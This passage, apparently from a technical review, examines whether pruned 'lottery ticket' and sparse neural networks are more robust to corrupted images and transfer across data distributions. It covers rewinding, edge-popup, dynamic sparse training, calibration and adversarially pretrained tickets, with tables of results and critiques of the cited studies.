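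In the CARD experiments, edge-popup also started from two-valued weights. When Diffenderfer and colleagues started it from ordinary random weights instead, the pruned network could still beat the dense one on corrupted images. The two-valued weights therefore don't fully explain the gains, although the gains were largest with them.

These methods reportedly shrink a ResNet-18 from 358 megabits to 1.12 at 90% sparsity. The smaller figure includes one bit for each surviving weight but no storage for recording which weights survive. Storing an arbitrary mask of that sparsity would take at least about 5 more megabits, which still leaves a very small network.

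### Which methods helped?

Across the five architectures, conventional pruning lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. Rewinding modestly raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Pruning at initialization raised accuracy on corrupted images the most, but sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on clean images.

The table shows clean accuracy followed by corruption accuracy for ResNet-18 in a second set of experiments, averaged over three networks trained without data augmentation (artificial changes to the training images). The dense network scored 95.1% on clean images and 73.7% on corrupted ones.

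| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.6 / 73.6 | 94.1 / 71.5 | 93.4 / 68.0 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 94.3 / 73.0 | 94.0 / 72.9 | 93.9 / 73.0 |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 / 74.4 | 95.2 / 74.3 | 95.1 / 74.3 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 / 75.7 | 95.6 / 76.1 | 95.7 / 75.6 |
| Edge-popup | 94.4 / 74.4 | 94.1 / 76.0 | 92.7 / 73.4 |
| Biprop | 94.1 / 74.3 | 93.6 / 74.6 | 92.1 / 73.4 |

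Learning-rate rewinding gained about two points on corrupted images and half a point on clean ones. Weight rewinding, the method that produces winning tickets, gained only 0.6 to 0.7 points on corrupted images. A gain that small is weak evidence with three networks per setting and no reported spread.

All six methods in the table rank weights across the whole network, so some layers lose a larger share than others. Diffenderfer and colleagues concluded from their first experiment that this makes edge-popup and biprop more robust than removing the same share from every layer. The ResNet-18 results don't consistently support that conclusion. At 80% sparsity, edge-popup reached 76.7% accuracy on corrupted images when it pruned every layer equally, 2.3 points more than with the whole-network ranking in the table.

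#### Pruning in many rounds

Kim's 2026 tickets lost accuracy on corrupted images at 80% sparsity, while these rewound networks gained some. One likely reason is that Kim pruned in a single round. To test the effect of extra rounds, Diffenderfer and colleagues turned fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one change at a time, using ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity. Fine-tuning for longer gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images, and resetting the learning-rate schedule raised it to 72.6%. Every version with four or more rounds reached at least 75%. Weight rewinding also needed several rounds to do well.

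#### Starting with a larger network

The hypothesis predicts larger gains in networks with more spare weights. The next table gives the change in corruption accuracy, in points, at 95% sparsity. WideResNet-18-2 is a ResNet-18 with layers twice as wide.

| Network | Weights | Dense accuracy | Weight rewinding | Learning-rate rewinding | Edge-popup | Biprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.8 million | 71.2% | −0.1 | +0.9 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
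| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 73.7% | +0.6 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 74.4% | +0.9 | +1.3 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-18-2 | 44.7 million | 74.6% | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

The trend is fairly clear, although these networks differ in design as well as size. It also fits the contrast Liebenwein and colleagues found between the small ResNet-20 and the very wide WRN16-8. Their VGG16 is harder to explain, because it lost accuracy despite having about 15 million weights.

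#### Was the dense network trained as well?

Thirteen rounds of learning-rate rewinding train the network for 2,084 epochs, compared with 160 for the dense network. Weight rewinding takes just as long to find its mask, but its final weights are trained for only about 160 epochs. Its gain on ResNet-18 was about a third of the gain from learning-rate rewinding. Extra training could therefore account for much of the advantage of learning-rate rewinding. A fair test would train a dense network for the same 13 learning-rate cycles without pruning, but Diffenderfer and colleagues compared against dense networks trained once.

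The dense versions of the smaller convolutional networks were trained with a different optimizer from the pruned versions, a constant learning rate, and no weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). These dense networks may have been poorly trained, which would inflate the gains from pruning. In the ResNet-18 comparison, the rewound networks used a slightly different architecture from the dense one, but this probably favored the dense network, since Diffenderfer and colleagues gave it the variant they had found more accurate and robust.

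### The Fourier test

CIFAR-10-C covers only some kinds of distortion, so a gain on it might depend on the choice of corruptions. The Fourier test measures robustness more systematically by adding one wave pattern at a time to every test image. A low-frequency pattern changes brightness gradually across the image, and a high-frequency pattern adds fine stripes. For an image X and a pattern U with frequencies i and j, the altered image is:

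X′ = X + r · ε · U(i, j)

The sign r is randomly +1 or −1, and ε sets the strength. These experiments used ε values of 3, 4 and 6. The test alters each color channel separately. Plotting the error rate for every pair of frequencies produces a heatmap with low frequencies at the center and high ones at the edges.

Diffenderfer and colleagues ran the test on Conv8, a small convolutional network, at 80% sparsity. Edge-popup and biprop, which prune at initialization, lowered the error at nearly every frequency, from gradual changes to fine-grained noise, and by up to 50 points for some patterns. Rewinding gave mild to moderate improvements over much of the range. Conventional pruning did the most harm, raising the error by 10 points at some frequencies.

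The size of the effect is less certain, because Conv8 is one of the networks whose dense version was trained differently from its pruned versions. Rewinding and pruning at initialization also did better in the ResNet-18 heatmaps, so the direction of the effect probably doesn't depend on that difference in training.

### Adding augmentation and ensembling

Six networks at 95% sparsity have 30% as many weights in total as one dense network, so Diffenderfer and colleagues combined sparse networks into ensembles and averaged their outputs. They trained half the networks in each ensemble with AugMix, which blends each training image with randomly altered copies of itself, and the other half on images with added Gaussian noise.

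Different kinds of training help with different corruptions. Noise training raised a dense ResNet-18's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 46.5% to 91.3%, but lowered its accuracy on images with altered contrast from 78.2% to 70.6%. With AugMix, accuracy was 81.7% on Gaussian noise and 91.0% on altered contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, which include Gaussian noise.

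The ensemble chooses between its two halves by comparing spectra:

1. Before testing, take 5,000 images from each augmented training set and measure how much of each image's variation lies at each frequency.
2. Take the reciprocal of each measurement and scale the resulting list to a length of one. The reciprocal gives more influence to high frequencies, where the two training sets differ most.
3. Do the same for a batch of 100 test images and average the results.
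4. Find the training image with the closest spectrum, and average the outputs of the networks trained with that image's augmentation.

This sent at least 96.8% of the images with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise to the noise-trained networks, and all the images with fog or altered contrast to the AugMix networks. It also sent every JPEG-compressed image to the AugMix networks, although the noise-trained networks did better on them. Because the method evaluates 100 images together, it is better suited to images that share the same corruption, such as those from a camera with a dirty lens, than to a stream of unrelated photographs.

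The results below show how much each ingredient contributed. The sparse networks use learning-rate rewinding.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18, no augmentation | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| Dense ResNet-18, AugMix | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| Dense WideResNet-18-2, AugMix | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| WideResNet-18-2 at 95% sparsity, AugMix | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Two sparse networks, one chosen per batch | 96.3% | 91.8% |
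| Six sparse networks, three chosen per batch | 96.8% | 92.75% |

AugMix accounts for 15.5 of the 19 points gained. Pruning adds 1.5 points, choosing between two networks adds 1.0, and averaging three adds about 1.0 more. The best single pruned network, at 96% sparsity, reached 91.24%, which is 1.9 points above the dense WideResNet.

Doubling the width of the dense network gained only 0.1 points. At 95% sparsity, the wider network beat a pruned ResNet-18 by 1.2 points (90.8% against 89.6%), so the larger starting size helped mainly after pruning. The study compared its ensembles only with single dense networks, so the gains from ensembling are not evidence for pruning. Six dense networks would probably have gained from averaging too, though they would take much more storage.

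RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks the ensemble first on CIFAR-10-C with 92.78%. NoisyMix, a 2022 method that combines augmentation with injected noise, has the same score, so pruning isn't the only way to reach it. A single network at 95% sparsity is fourth with 90.94%. The top four entries all date from February 2022 or earlier, which suggests that researchers have largely stopped competing on this benchmark.

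### Changing the mask during training

Dynamic sparse training usually starts with a sparse random network and changes its mask as the weights learn. At regular intervals, it removes some connections and grows others. The resulting networks are not tickets, because nobody retrains them from their early weights with a fixed mask. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, proposed that this kind of training makes networks more robust to corruption at low sparsity, between 10% and 50%. They tested four algorithms, all of which remove the smallest weights:

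- **SET** grows the same number of connections at random.
- **RigL** grows connections where the gradient of the loss is largest.
- **MEST** starts with slightly more weights than its target and gradually gives up the extra ones.
- **GraNet** starts much denser and grows fewer connections than it removes until it reaches the target.

Wu and colleagues tested MEST and GraNet with both random and gradient-based growth. The table shows corruption accuracy in percent for the gradient-based versions. ImageNet-C̄ contains ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC simulates effects such as camera movement and fog in three-dimensional scenes, and UCF101 consists of videos of human actions.

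| Test data | Network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG16 | 40% | 73.32 | 73.64 | 73.47 | 73.32 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65 | 52.56 | 52.56 | 51.78 |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42 | 16.46 | 16.50 | 15.82 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38 | 38.70 | 38.64 | 38.72 |
| ImageNet-C̄ | ResNet-50 | 10% | 40.38 | 41.44 | 40.50 | 41.07 |
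| ImageNet-3DCC | ResNet-50 | 10% | 43.62 | 44.08 | 43.87 | 44.46 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base (a transformer) | 10% | 54.68 | 54.73 | 55.15 | 54.94 |
| Corrupted UCF101 | 3D ResNet-50 | 10% | 51.14 | 52.71 | 53.00 | 53.57 |
| Corrupted UCF101 | I3D | 10% | 53.58 | 55.00 | 56.30 | 55.21 |

Wu and colleagues state that every algorithm beat dense training in all nine settings, but their figures show 26 wins and a tie for GraNet on CIFAR-10-C. The gains were small on images, at most 1.1 points, and ranged from 1.4 to 2.7 points on video. On CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, sparse networks generally stayed ahead up to 70% sparsity. On CIFAR-10-C they were ahead only at certain sparsities, so highlighting one of those makes the method look more reliable than it was.

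In theory, RigL needed about 40% less computation for training at 40% sparsity, but only about 5% less at 10% sparsity on ImageNet. Ordinary hardware would achieve little of either saving.

#### Does the changing mask cause the gain?

The CIFAR and TinyImageNet experiments used three random seeds per setting, but the summary doesn't report how much results varied across seeds. The lack of sparse networks with fixed random masks is a more serious gap, because without them we can't tell whether the gains came from changing the mask or from having fewer weights.

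One test combined SET with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. SET beat dense training on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 0.92 points without Mixup (52.60% against 51.68%) but by only 0.18 points with it (54.93% against 54.75%). Mixup seems to supply most of the same benefit as SET, although Wu and colleagues call the two methods complementary. Sparsity may add little to a network already trained with good augmentation.

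Wu and colleagues also removed different frequencies from clean images to test which ones the networks relied on. When they removed high frequencies, which blurs an image, the dynamically trained networks stayed more accurate than the dense ones. When they removed low frequencies, both kinds of network did about equally badly. Sparse training therefore seems to make networks rely less on fine detail, the part of an image that noise damages most.

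The results by corruption type fit that explanation. MEST at 10% sparsity improved accuracy on the harshest Gaussian and impulse noise by nearly 25% relative to the dense ResNet-50. Since its average gain over all of ImageNet-C was only 0.26 points, it must have gained little or lost accuracy elsewhere. The heavily pruned networks of Hooker and colleagues lost the most accuracy on noise, so sparsity can help or hurt accuracy on noisy images, depending on how many weights one removes and how one trains the rest.

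Results on natural shifts were mixed. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, RigL raised accuracy from 37.84% to 40.04%, and the other two algorithms raised it by about half a point. On ImageNetV2, accuracy differed little, with the dense network averaging 71.79% and the sparse ones between 71.64% and 72.13%.

### Removing whole layers

In *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues (2023) removed entire blocks, each containing two convolutional layers, from untrained ResNets. They ranked the blocks with GraSP, a score based on each random weight and its gradient, and then trained the remaining network on clean CIFAR-10 images. A network with fewer layers runs faster on ordinary hardware, and ResNet-56 trained about twice as fast with 12 blocks removed.

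The table gives the difference from the dense network in percentage points. CIFAR-10.2 is a newly collected test set without artificial corruption.

| Network | Blocks removed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 1 | +1.13 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-32 | 3 | −0.05 | −1.15 |
| ResNet-32 | 4 | +1.61 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-56 | 3 | +0.59 | +0.70 |
| ResNet-56 | 4 | +3.73 | +1.75 |
| ResNet-56 | 5 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
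| ResNet-56 | 12 | +1.98 | −1.95 |

Five of the seven networks improved on corrupted images, and the other two got only slightly worse. But the gains follow no pattern. Removing a fourth block from ResNet-56 raised the gain from 0.59 to 3.73 points, and removing a fifth eliminated it. Differences between training runs could produce changes this large, and the table doesn't show how large those differences are.

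Jordao and colleagues call the corrupted images adversarial, but these results don't measure resistance to an attacker. They are also weak evidence of how pruned networks perform on new data sources, since the ResNet-56 with 12 blocks removed gained about two points on corrupted images but lost about two on CIFAR-10.2.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to make sparse networks robust by looking for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *SAFE* (2025) reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than an established pruning method based on constrained optimization. *S2AP* (2025) applies a related idea to the scores that determine which weights are pruned. For a VGG network at 95% sparsity, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.08 points with one pruning method and 0.18 with another, gains too small to matter in practice. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware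 Minimization* (2026) combines the search for flat minima with gradual pruning and tests the combination on corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images.

These experiments mainly compare methods of making sparse networks, so they don't show whether learning-rate rewinding would still beat a dense network trained for just as long.

*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports a strong ticket, an untrained ResNet-50 subnetwork, with 83.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.5% sparsity. The paper describes this as nearly twice the sparsity at which edge-popup reaches similar accuracy. But Diffenderfer and colleagues had already reported 94.8% for edge-popup on ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity, so the advantage may depend on how the edge-popup baseline was run.

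The standard corruption tests are also becoming less useful for large models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scraped training sets already contain blurred and JPEG-compressed images. Most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore no longer a distribution shift for models trained on such data. Testing whether pruning makes those models more robust would require distortions that their training data lacks.

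## Does a ticket found on one data distribution work when retrained on another?

A ticket found on one data distribution usually works when retrained on another, up to about 80% or 90% sparsity and on a similar task, though it often loses a few points. Whether the ticket's particular connections explain this is less clear, because most of the experiments did not include a random mask for comparison. Tickets from pretrained image classifiers transfer better when the pretraining used adversarial examples. Dense networks show the same advantage, so much of it probably comes from the pretrained weights rather than the mask.

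To test this, researchers take a mask m from a source dataset, choose starting weights θ, and train m⊙θ on a target dataset. Success means that the sparse structure is useful beyond its source, not that the network trained on the source would have performed well on the target data.

Even in dense networks, a training method can improve accuracy on a new distribution after fine-tuning without improving it beforehand. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that adversarial training in a source domain did not improve accuracy in a new domain without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, adversarially trained networks often do better than ordinary ones.

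### From one kind of product review to another

In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) moved tickets between five categories of Amazon reviews: books, electronics, movies, CDs and home goods. The network classified each review as positive or negative. Each category had 20,000 training reviews, half of them positive and none with a neutral three-star rating.

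They split all the text into word pieces from a shared vocabulary of 8,000, so that the network could represent nearly all the text in every category. They then compared how often each category used each piece. Electronics and home goods were the most alike, and CDs and home goods the least. The wording changed between categories but the task did not, so this is a fairly mild shift.

The model was a small convolutional network that looks at three, four or five word pieces at a time. Each round of iterative magnitude pruning removed 35% of the surviving weights from every layer, and after 20 rounds only about 0.02% were left. For nine transfers between categories, Desai and colleagues compared three kinds of sparse network, all trained on the target category:

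- the source mask with its original initial weights
- the source mask with new random weights
- a ticket found on the target category itself

Tickets from books and electronics lost 3% to 5% in accuracy when retrained on the target category, at sparsities up to 90%. Accuracy declined steadily at higher sparsities. Masks from the CD reviews did better than the target category's own tickets, even above 99% sparsity. This is odd because the dense network performed worst on CDs, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be a coincidence.

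They conclude that tickets transfer "without much loss". A loss of 3% to 5% is small for a network that keeps only a tenth of its weights, but it is several times the half-point margin Ma and colleagues allowed for a winning ticket on CIFAR-10. By that standard, most of these networks would not count as winning tickets on the new data.

#### Did the starting weights matter?

Up to about 96% sparsity, the original initial weights were hardly better than new random ones, and they were slightly worse for masks from the book reviews. At higher sparsity, networks with new random weights became unstable and lost accuracy much faster than those with the original weights. Desai and colleagues call this change a phase transition. They place it near 96% in their results and near 99% in their conclusion, and say it depends on the dataset.

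So at the sparsities most people would use, anything that carried over must have been in the mask. But the experiment did not compare that mask with a random one. Every layer lost the same share of its weights, so the mask could not have carried over a better way of dividing weights among the layers. It could only carry over the choice of individual connections, which in Kim's image experiments added about half a point on corrupted images and almost nothing on clean ones. A random mask might therefore have done nearly as well on the reviews.

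The network's design may also explain part of the loss. Each of the 8,000 word pieces has a vector of 417 numbers, so these vectors make up about 3.3 million of the network's roughly 4 million weights. A mask found on book reviews therefore mostly determines which parts of the word vectors are kept, and it may remove parts that matter for words common in headphone reviews.

Desai and colleagues had federated learning in mind, a use for which a small loss could be acceptable. In this setting, many devices train a shared model on private data that the central server never sees. The server could find a ticket on its own data and send the devices only the surviving weights to retrain.

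### Different data, different masks

*Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) trained identically initialized copies of a network on different image datasets and pruned each one separately. Each ticket did best on its own dataset, but tickets from the other datasets were generally competitive. In LeNet, masks from different datasets had only 6% to 10% of their surviving weights in common. This low overlap suggests that transfer doesn't depend on finding the right connections, since tickets from similar datasets would then share many of them.

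The LeNet tickets in the transfer tests had about 85% sparsity. Two random masks at that sparsity would share 15% of the weights each keeps, or about 8% of the weights that at least one of them keeps. The measured overlap is thus about what chance would produce. Many different masks seem to work for the same data, and a successful transfer is weak evidence that a ticket's connections are generally useful.

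The dataset used to find a ticket still matters in some settings. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2019 that tickets from larger datasets tend to transfer better. They transferred the mask and the initial weights together, so their result doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

A ticket taken from a pretrained model can keep weights that already encode useful features. In models that combine images and text, *Playing Lottery Tickets with Vision and Language* (2021) found that tickets from every task transferred well to the others. A single subnetwork chosen on the pretraining task kept 98% of the dense model's accuracy at 60% sparsity and 96% at 70%. Tickets found on the target task usually did best, especially at high sparsity. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Object Recognition* (2020) likewise found that pruning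 directly on the target task worked better than transferring a ticket from ImageNet. In BERT, a pretrained language model, transfer depends heavily on the source task, according to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020).

A new search on the target data usually finds a better sparse network, so reusing a ticket is mainly a way to save computation.

### Calibrating confidence before pruning

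A calibrated classifier that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, but most networks are overconfident. In *Calibrate and Prune*, Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) suspected that overconfidence also harms the choice of mask. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which they argued are both the most useful and the most likely to cause overconfidence. Discouraging overconfidence when training the dense network should then help pruning select better connections.

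They tried several ways to do this, including Mixup. Another method runs each image through the network several times while dropout switches off random neurons. If the predictions vary a lot, the network is unsure, and training pushes its answer toward equal probabilities for all the classes. For image i, the loss is:

(1 − αᵢ) · (ordinary classification loss) + αᵢ · KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the network's average prediction, U gives every class the same probability, and KL measures how far pᵢ is from U. The weight αᵢ comes from the variation among the predictions. The paper introduces a third method, which applies the push at full strength when the prediction is wrong and more weakly when it is right and confident.

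On ordinary CIFAR-10, tickets from calibrated ResNet-18s were 0.3 to 0.5 points more accurate than tickets from an uncalibrated one. Venkatesh and colleagues then retrained the tickets on new data in two experiments.

The paper split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into two halves, CIFAR-10a and CIFAR-10b, with equal numbers from each class. It found tickets on CIFAR-10a and retrained them on CIFAR-10b, where calibrated tickets scored about one point higher than uncalibrated ones. The paper calls this a moderately severe shift, but both halves come from the same distribution, so the experiment tests whether a ticket depends on the particular images used to find it.

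**CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C.** Each target set contained images with one of 12 corruptions at the highest severity. For each corruption, the tickets were retrained on 9,000 images and tested on another 1,000. Calibration helped for every corruption except altered contrast, with gains of 10 to 12 points for fog, frost and snow.

Gains that large are well beyond the noise expected from 1,000 test images. But because these networks trained on foggy images, the gains don't measure how a finished ticket would perform on fog that was absent from its training data.

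It is also unclear whether the gains came from the mask or from the starting weights. The tickets restarted from weights saved after one epoch of training on clean CIFAR-10, and in the calibrated runs that epoch presumably included the calibration method. With only 9,000 target images, better starting weights could help a lot. Giving the calibrated and uncalibrated masks the same starting weights would separate the two effects. The experiments also compared tickets only with each other, so they don't show whether any ticket matched a dense network retrained on the same corrupted images.

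The retrained tickets were more accurate and better calibrated. The better calibration is only partly reassuring for a company replacing one network with another because, as Kim points out, an average calibration score can improve while many individual images cross the confidence threshold a system uses.

### Double-win tickets

A ticket may need to work in two kinds of retraining. Some users will fine-tune it on ordinary images, and others will use adversarial training because they expect attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training*, defined a double-win ticket as a subnetwork of a pretrained model that matches the full pretrained model on three measures:

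- clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning
- clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning
- robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning

They counted a result as a match if it was within one standard deviation of the dense network's, over three runs. Their dense networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet with ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, or a fast version of adversarial training that uses a single attack step. They pruned each network on ImageNet, returning the surviving weights to their pretrained values after every round. They fine-tuned the ticket on a new dataset only after pruning, so the mask contained no information about the target task.

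The table gives the highest sparsity at which a double-win ticket turned up. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.26% | 73.79% | 0% |
| Fast adversarial | 89.26% | 79.03% | 79.03% |
| Adversarial | 91.41% | 83.22% | 96.48% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial pretraining made little difference to how sparse a ticket could be. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the share of weights needed from 26% to 17%. On SVHN, ordinary pretraining produced no double-win ticket, while adversarial pretraining produced one with 3.5% of the weights.

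Chen and colleagues did test random masks on the adversarially pretrained network, and these passed only up to 20% sparsity on CIFAR-10 and at no sparsity on CIFAR-100. The gap between tickets and random masks is much larger here than in networks trained from scratch, but random masks are also easier to beat here, because removing random weights from a pretrained network damages learned features, which a randomly initialized network doesn't yet have.

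One-shot magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest pretrained weights all at once with no retraining on ImageNet, was a stronger baseline. It reached 89.26% sparsity on CIFAR-10 and 79.03% on CIFAR-100, within about four points of the full iterative search, so the mask helps mostly by keeping the large pretrained weights. Adversarial training between pruning rounds gave the same maximum sparsities as ordinary training but took much more computation.

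#### Are the gains in robustness real?

On CIFAR-10, some tickets resisted attack better than the dense network. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially pretrained dense network had a robust accuracy of 47.1%, compared with 56.0% for its ticket at 89.26% sparsity. Pruning can make a network seem more robust merely by making its gradients less useful to the attacker, so Chen and colleagues also attacked with images made to fool a different network. The ticket was still more accurate, at 62.8% compared with 55.5% for the dense network.

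That result makes the illusion less likely, but a transfer attack is weaker than a direct one, and AutoAttack would have been a stricter test. Overfitting in the dense network is another possible explanation. Adversarial training is prone to overfitting, and the ticket's smaller number of weights may have limited it.

#### When target data are scarce

Robust pretraining still helped with 10% or 1% of the target training data, but on SVHN its advantage disappeared at high sparsity. Tickets from the adversarially pretrained network beat the dense network they came from by up to 22.5 percentage points in clean accuracy and 9.0 in robust accuracy. With fast adversarial pretraining, the largest gains over the dense network were less than one percentage point.

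Fast adversarial pretraining takes less compute and is a weaker defense than full adversarial pretraining, but it often gave better tickets at middling sparsity. On CIFAR-10, its lead in clean accuracy reached 31.0 points. At higher sparsity, full adversarial pretraining gave better tickets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fast version leads to flatter minima.

Differences of 20 or 30 points between such similar networks suggest that some of the adversarially pretrained ones trained badly on so few images. These figures are also the largest differences found, not averages. The evidence that robust pretraining helps when data is scarce is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much it helps, because dense networks also benefit. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found higher accuracy on all six target datasets, especially with fewer training images.

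### When do robust tickets transfer better?

Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, tested whether adversarial pretraining helps tickets transfer to a new task even if nobody will attack the final network. They called subnetworks drawn from robustly pretrained models "robust tickets" and those from ordinary pretrained models "natural tickets". They judged both mostly by clean accuracy on the new task.

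ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet were pruned with three methods. One-shot magnitude pruning needs no retraining. Iterative magnitude pruning was run on either ImageNet or the target task, with adversarial training for the robust tickets. In the third method, the pretrained weights stay frozen, and training only determines which ones to keep for each target task, much as edge-popup does with random weights.

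Robust tickets did better in most of the comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Fu and colleagues used one-shot pruning and fine-tuned all the surviving weights, the ResNet-50 ticket led by 1.95 points on CIFAR-100 at 70% sparsity, and the ResNet-18 ticket still led by 2.38 points at 99%. When they froze the ticket and trained only a new final layer, the ResNet-50 ticket led by more than 11.75 points on CIFAR-100 at sparsities up to 92%. The quality of pretraining matters more in this setting because frozen features can't adapt to the new task.

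Robust tickets also kept their advantage when pruning removed whole rows, kernels or channels, but the advantage shrank as the removed blocks got larger. They also did better at labeling each pixel of an image by object, mainly at low sparsity. Randomized smoothing, which makes a network robust by adding noise to its inputs, produced better tickets than ordinary pretraining but worse ones than adversarial pretraining.

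Natural tickets outperformed robust tickets in one of the iterative pruning tests, for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 above 95% sparsity. Fu and colleagues suggest that so few pretrained weights remain at that point that the robust ticket inherits little robustness, while the natural ticket still benefits from a source model that is more accurate on ImageNet.

They also measured accuracy under attack and how well the tickets detect images unlike the training data. The detection score is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. Each cell gives the robust ticket's result first.

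| Network and sparsity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20% | 96.30 / 95.79% | 55.83 / 27.89% | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, 89% | 95.31 / 94.74% | 47.69 / 19.90% | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 97.60 / 96.66% | 67.40 / 42.66% | 0.80 / 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, 89% | 95.72 / 95.77% | 55.32 / 30.79% | 0.78 / 0.76 |

In the table, the robust ResNet-18 tickets were worse at detection at every sparsity tested, although the text says that robust tickets did "consistently" better on all three measures. Robust tickets were consistently much more accurate under attack, but that accuracy fell steadily as sparsity rose. Between 20% and 89% sparsity, the robust ResNet-50 ticket lost 12 points of accuracy under attack and less than two points of clean accuracy.

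Robust pretraining also helps dense networks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.1% to 81.2% with frozen features and from 86.2% to 89.2% with full fine-tuning. Those gains are at least as large as those Fu and colleagues report for ResNet-50 tickets on the same dataset. Tickets seem to retain the benefit of robust pretraining, but there is no sign here that pruning increases it.

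### Does the domain gap explain the difference?

Fu and colleagues propose that robust tickets perform better when the target images are far from ImageNet. They compared frozen ResNet-18 tickets on 12 datasets and measured distance with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections.

| Dataset | FID from ImageNet | Better ticket |
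|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 205.0 | Robust |
| Aircraft | 198.3 | Robust |
| CIFAR-100 | 190.3 | Robust |
| Pets | 173.2 | Robust |
| Flowers | 153.8 | Robust |
| Cars | 150.9 | Robust |
| Food | 116.0 | Tie |
| DTD (textures) | 97.3 | Natural |
| Birdsnap | 92.6 | Tie |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67.7 | Natural |
| Caltech-101 | 56.7 | Robust |
| Caltech-256 | 27.5 | Tie |

Robust tickets won on all six of the most distant datasets, which would happen less than 1% of the time if their seven wins had fallen at random. Their seventh win was on Caltech-101, the second-closest dataset, which is a clear exception to the claim that they only tie or lose at short distances.

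FID probably doesn't measure how unfamiliar the images are. Pets contains only cats and dogs, which are common in ImageNet, yet its FID is six times that of Caltech-256. FID compares whole datasets, so a dataset with a single kind of subject can have a high FID even if ImageNet contains many similar photographs.

Experiments on dense networks give the idea partial support. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) also found that the advantage of robust pretraining grew with distance from the source dataset, though it measured distance differently. Pretrained on ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 beat the standard one by 26 points on SVHN and 9 on CIFAR-10, but lost by 10 points on Cars and 2 on Flowers. The paper considers Cars and Flowers close to ImageNet, whereas they are far from it by FID. Both papers report that distance predicts which network transfers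 better, but they disagree about which datasets are distant and which network does better on them.

In the same paper, the robust network transferred better than the ordinary one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (44.9% vs. 35.8%) but worse from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (74.5% vs. 80.2%). No symmetric distance, such as FID, can explain this reversal, because the distance between the two datasets is the same in both directions. The paper's explanation is that CIFAR-100, the harder task, needs features that an ordinary network discards when it learns CIFAR-10.

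The strength of the attack used in pretraining also matters. That study used one strength, ε = 3, for all its ImageNet transfers. Salman and colleagues chose the best strength for each dataset, and their robust network outperformed the standard one on Cars, 51.4% to 44.5%. The studies differ in other ways too, but the distance from ImageNet to Cars was the same in both, so distance alone can't determine which network transfers better.

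The best attack strength was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected image detail was the reason. Robust training teaches a network to ignore small changes, which does little harm on enlarged CIFAR images but can make the network miss fine differences, such as those between two car models. When they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged them again, attack strength affected all the datasets in much the same way.

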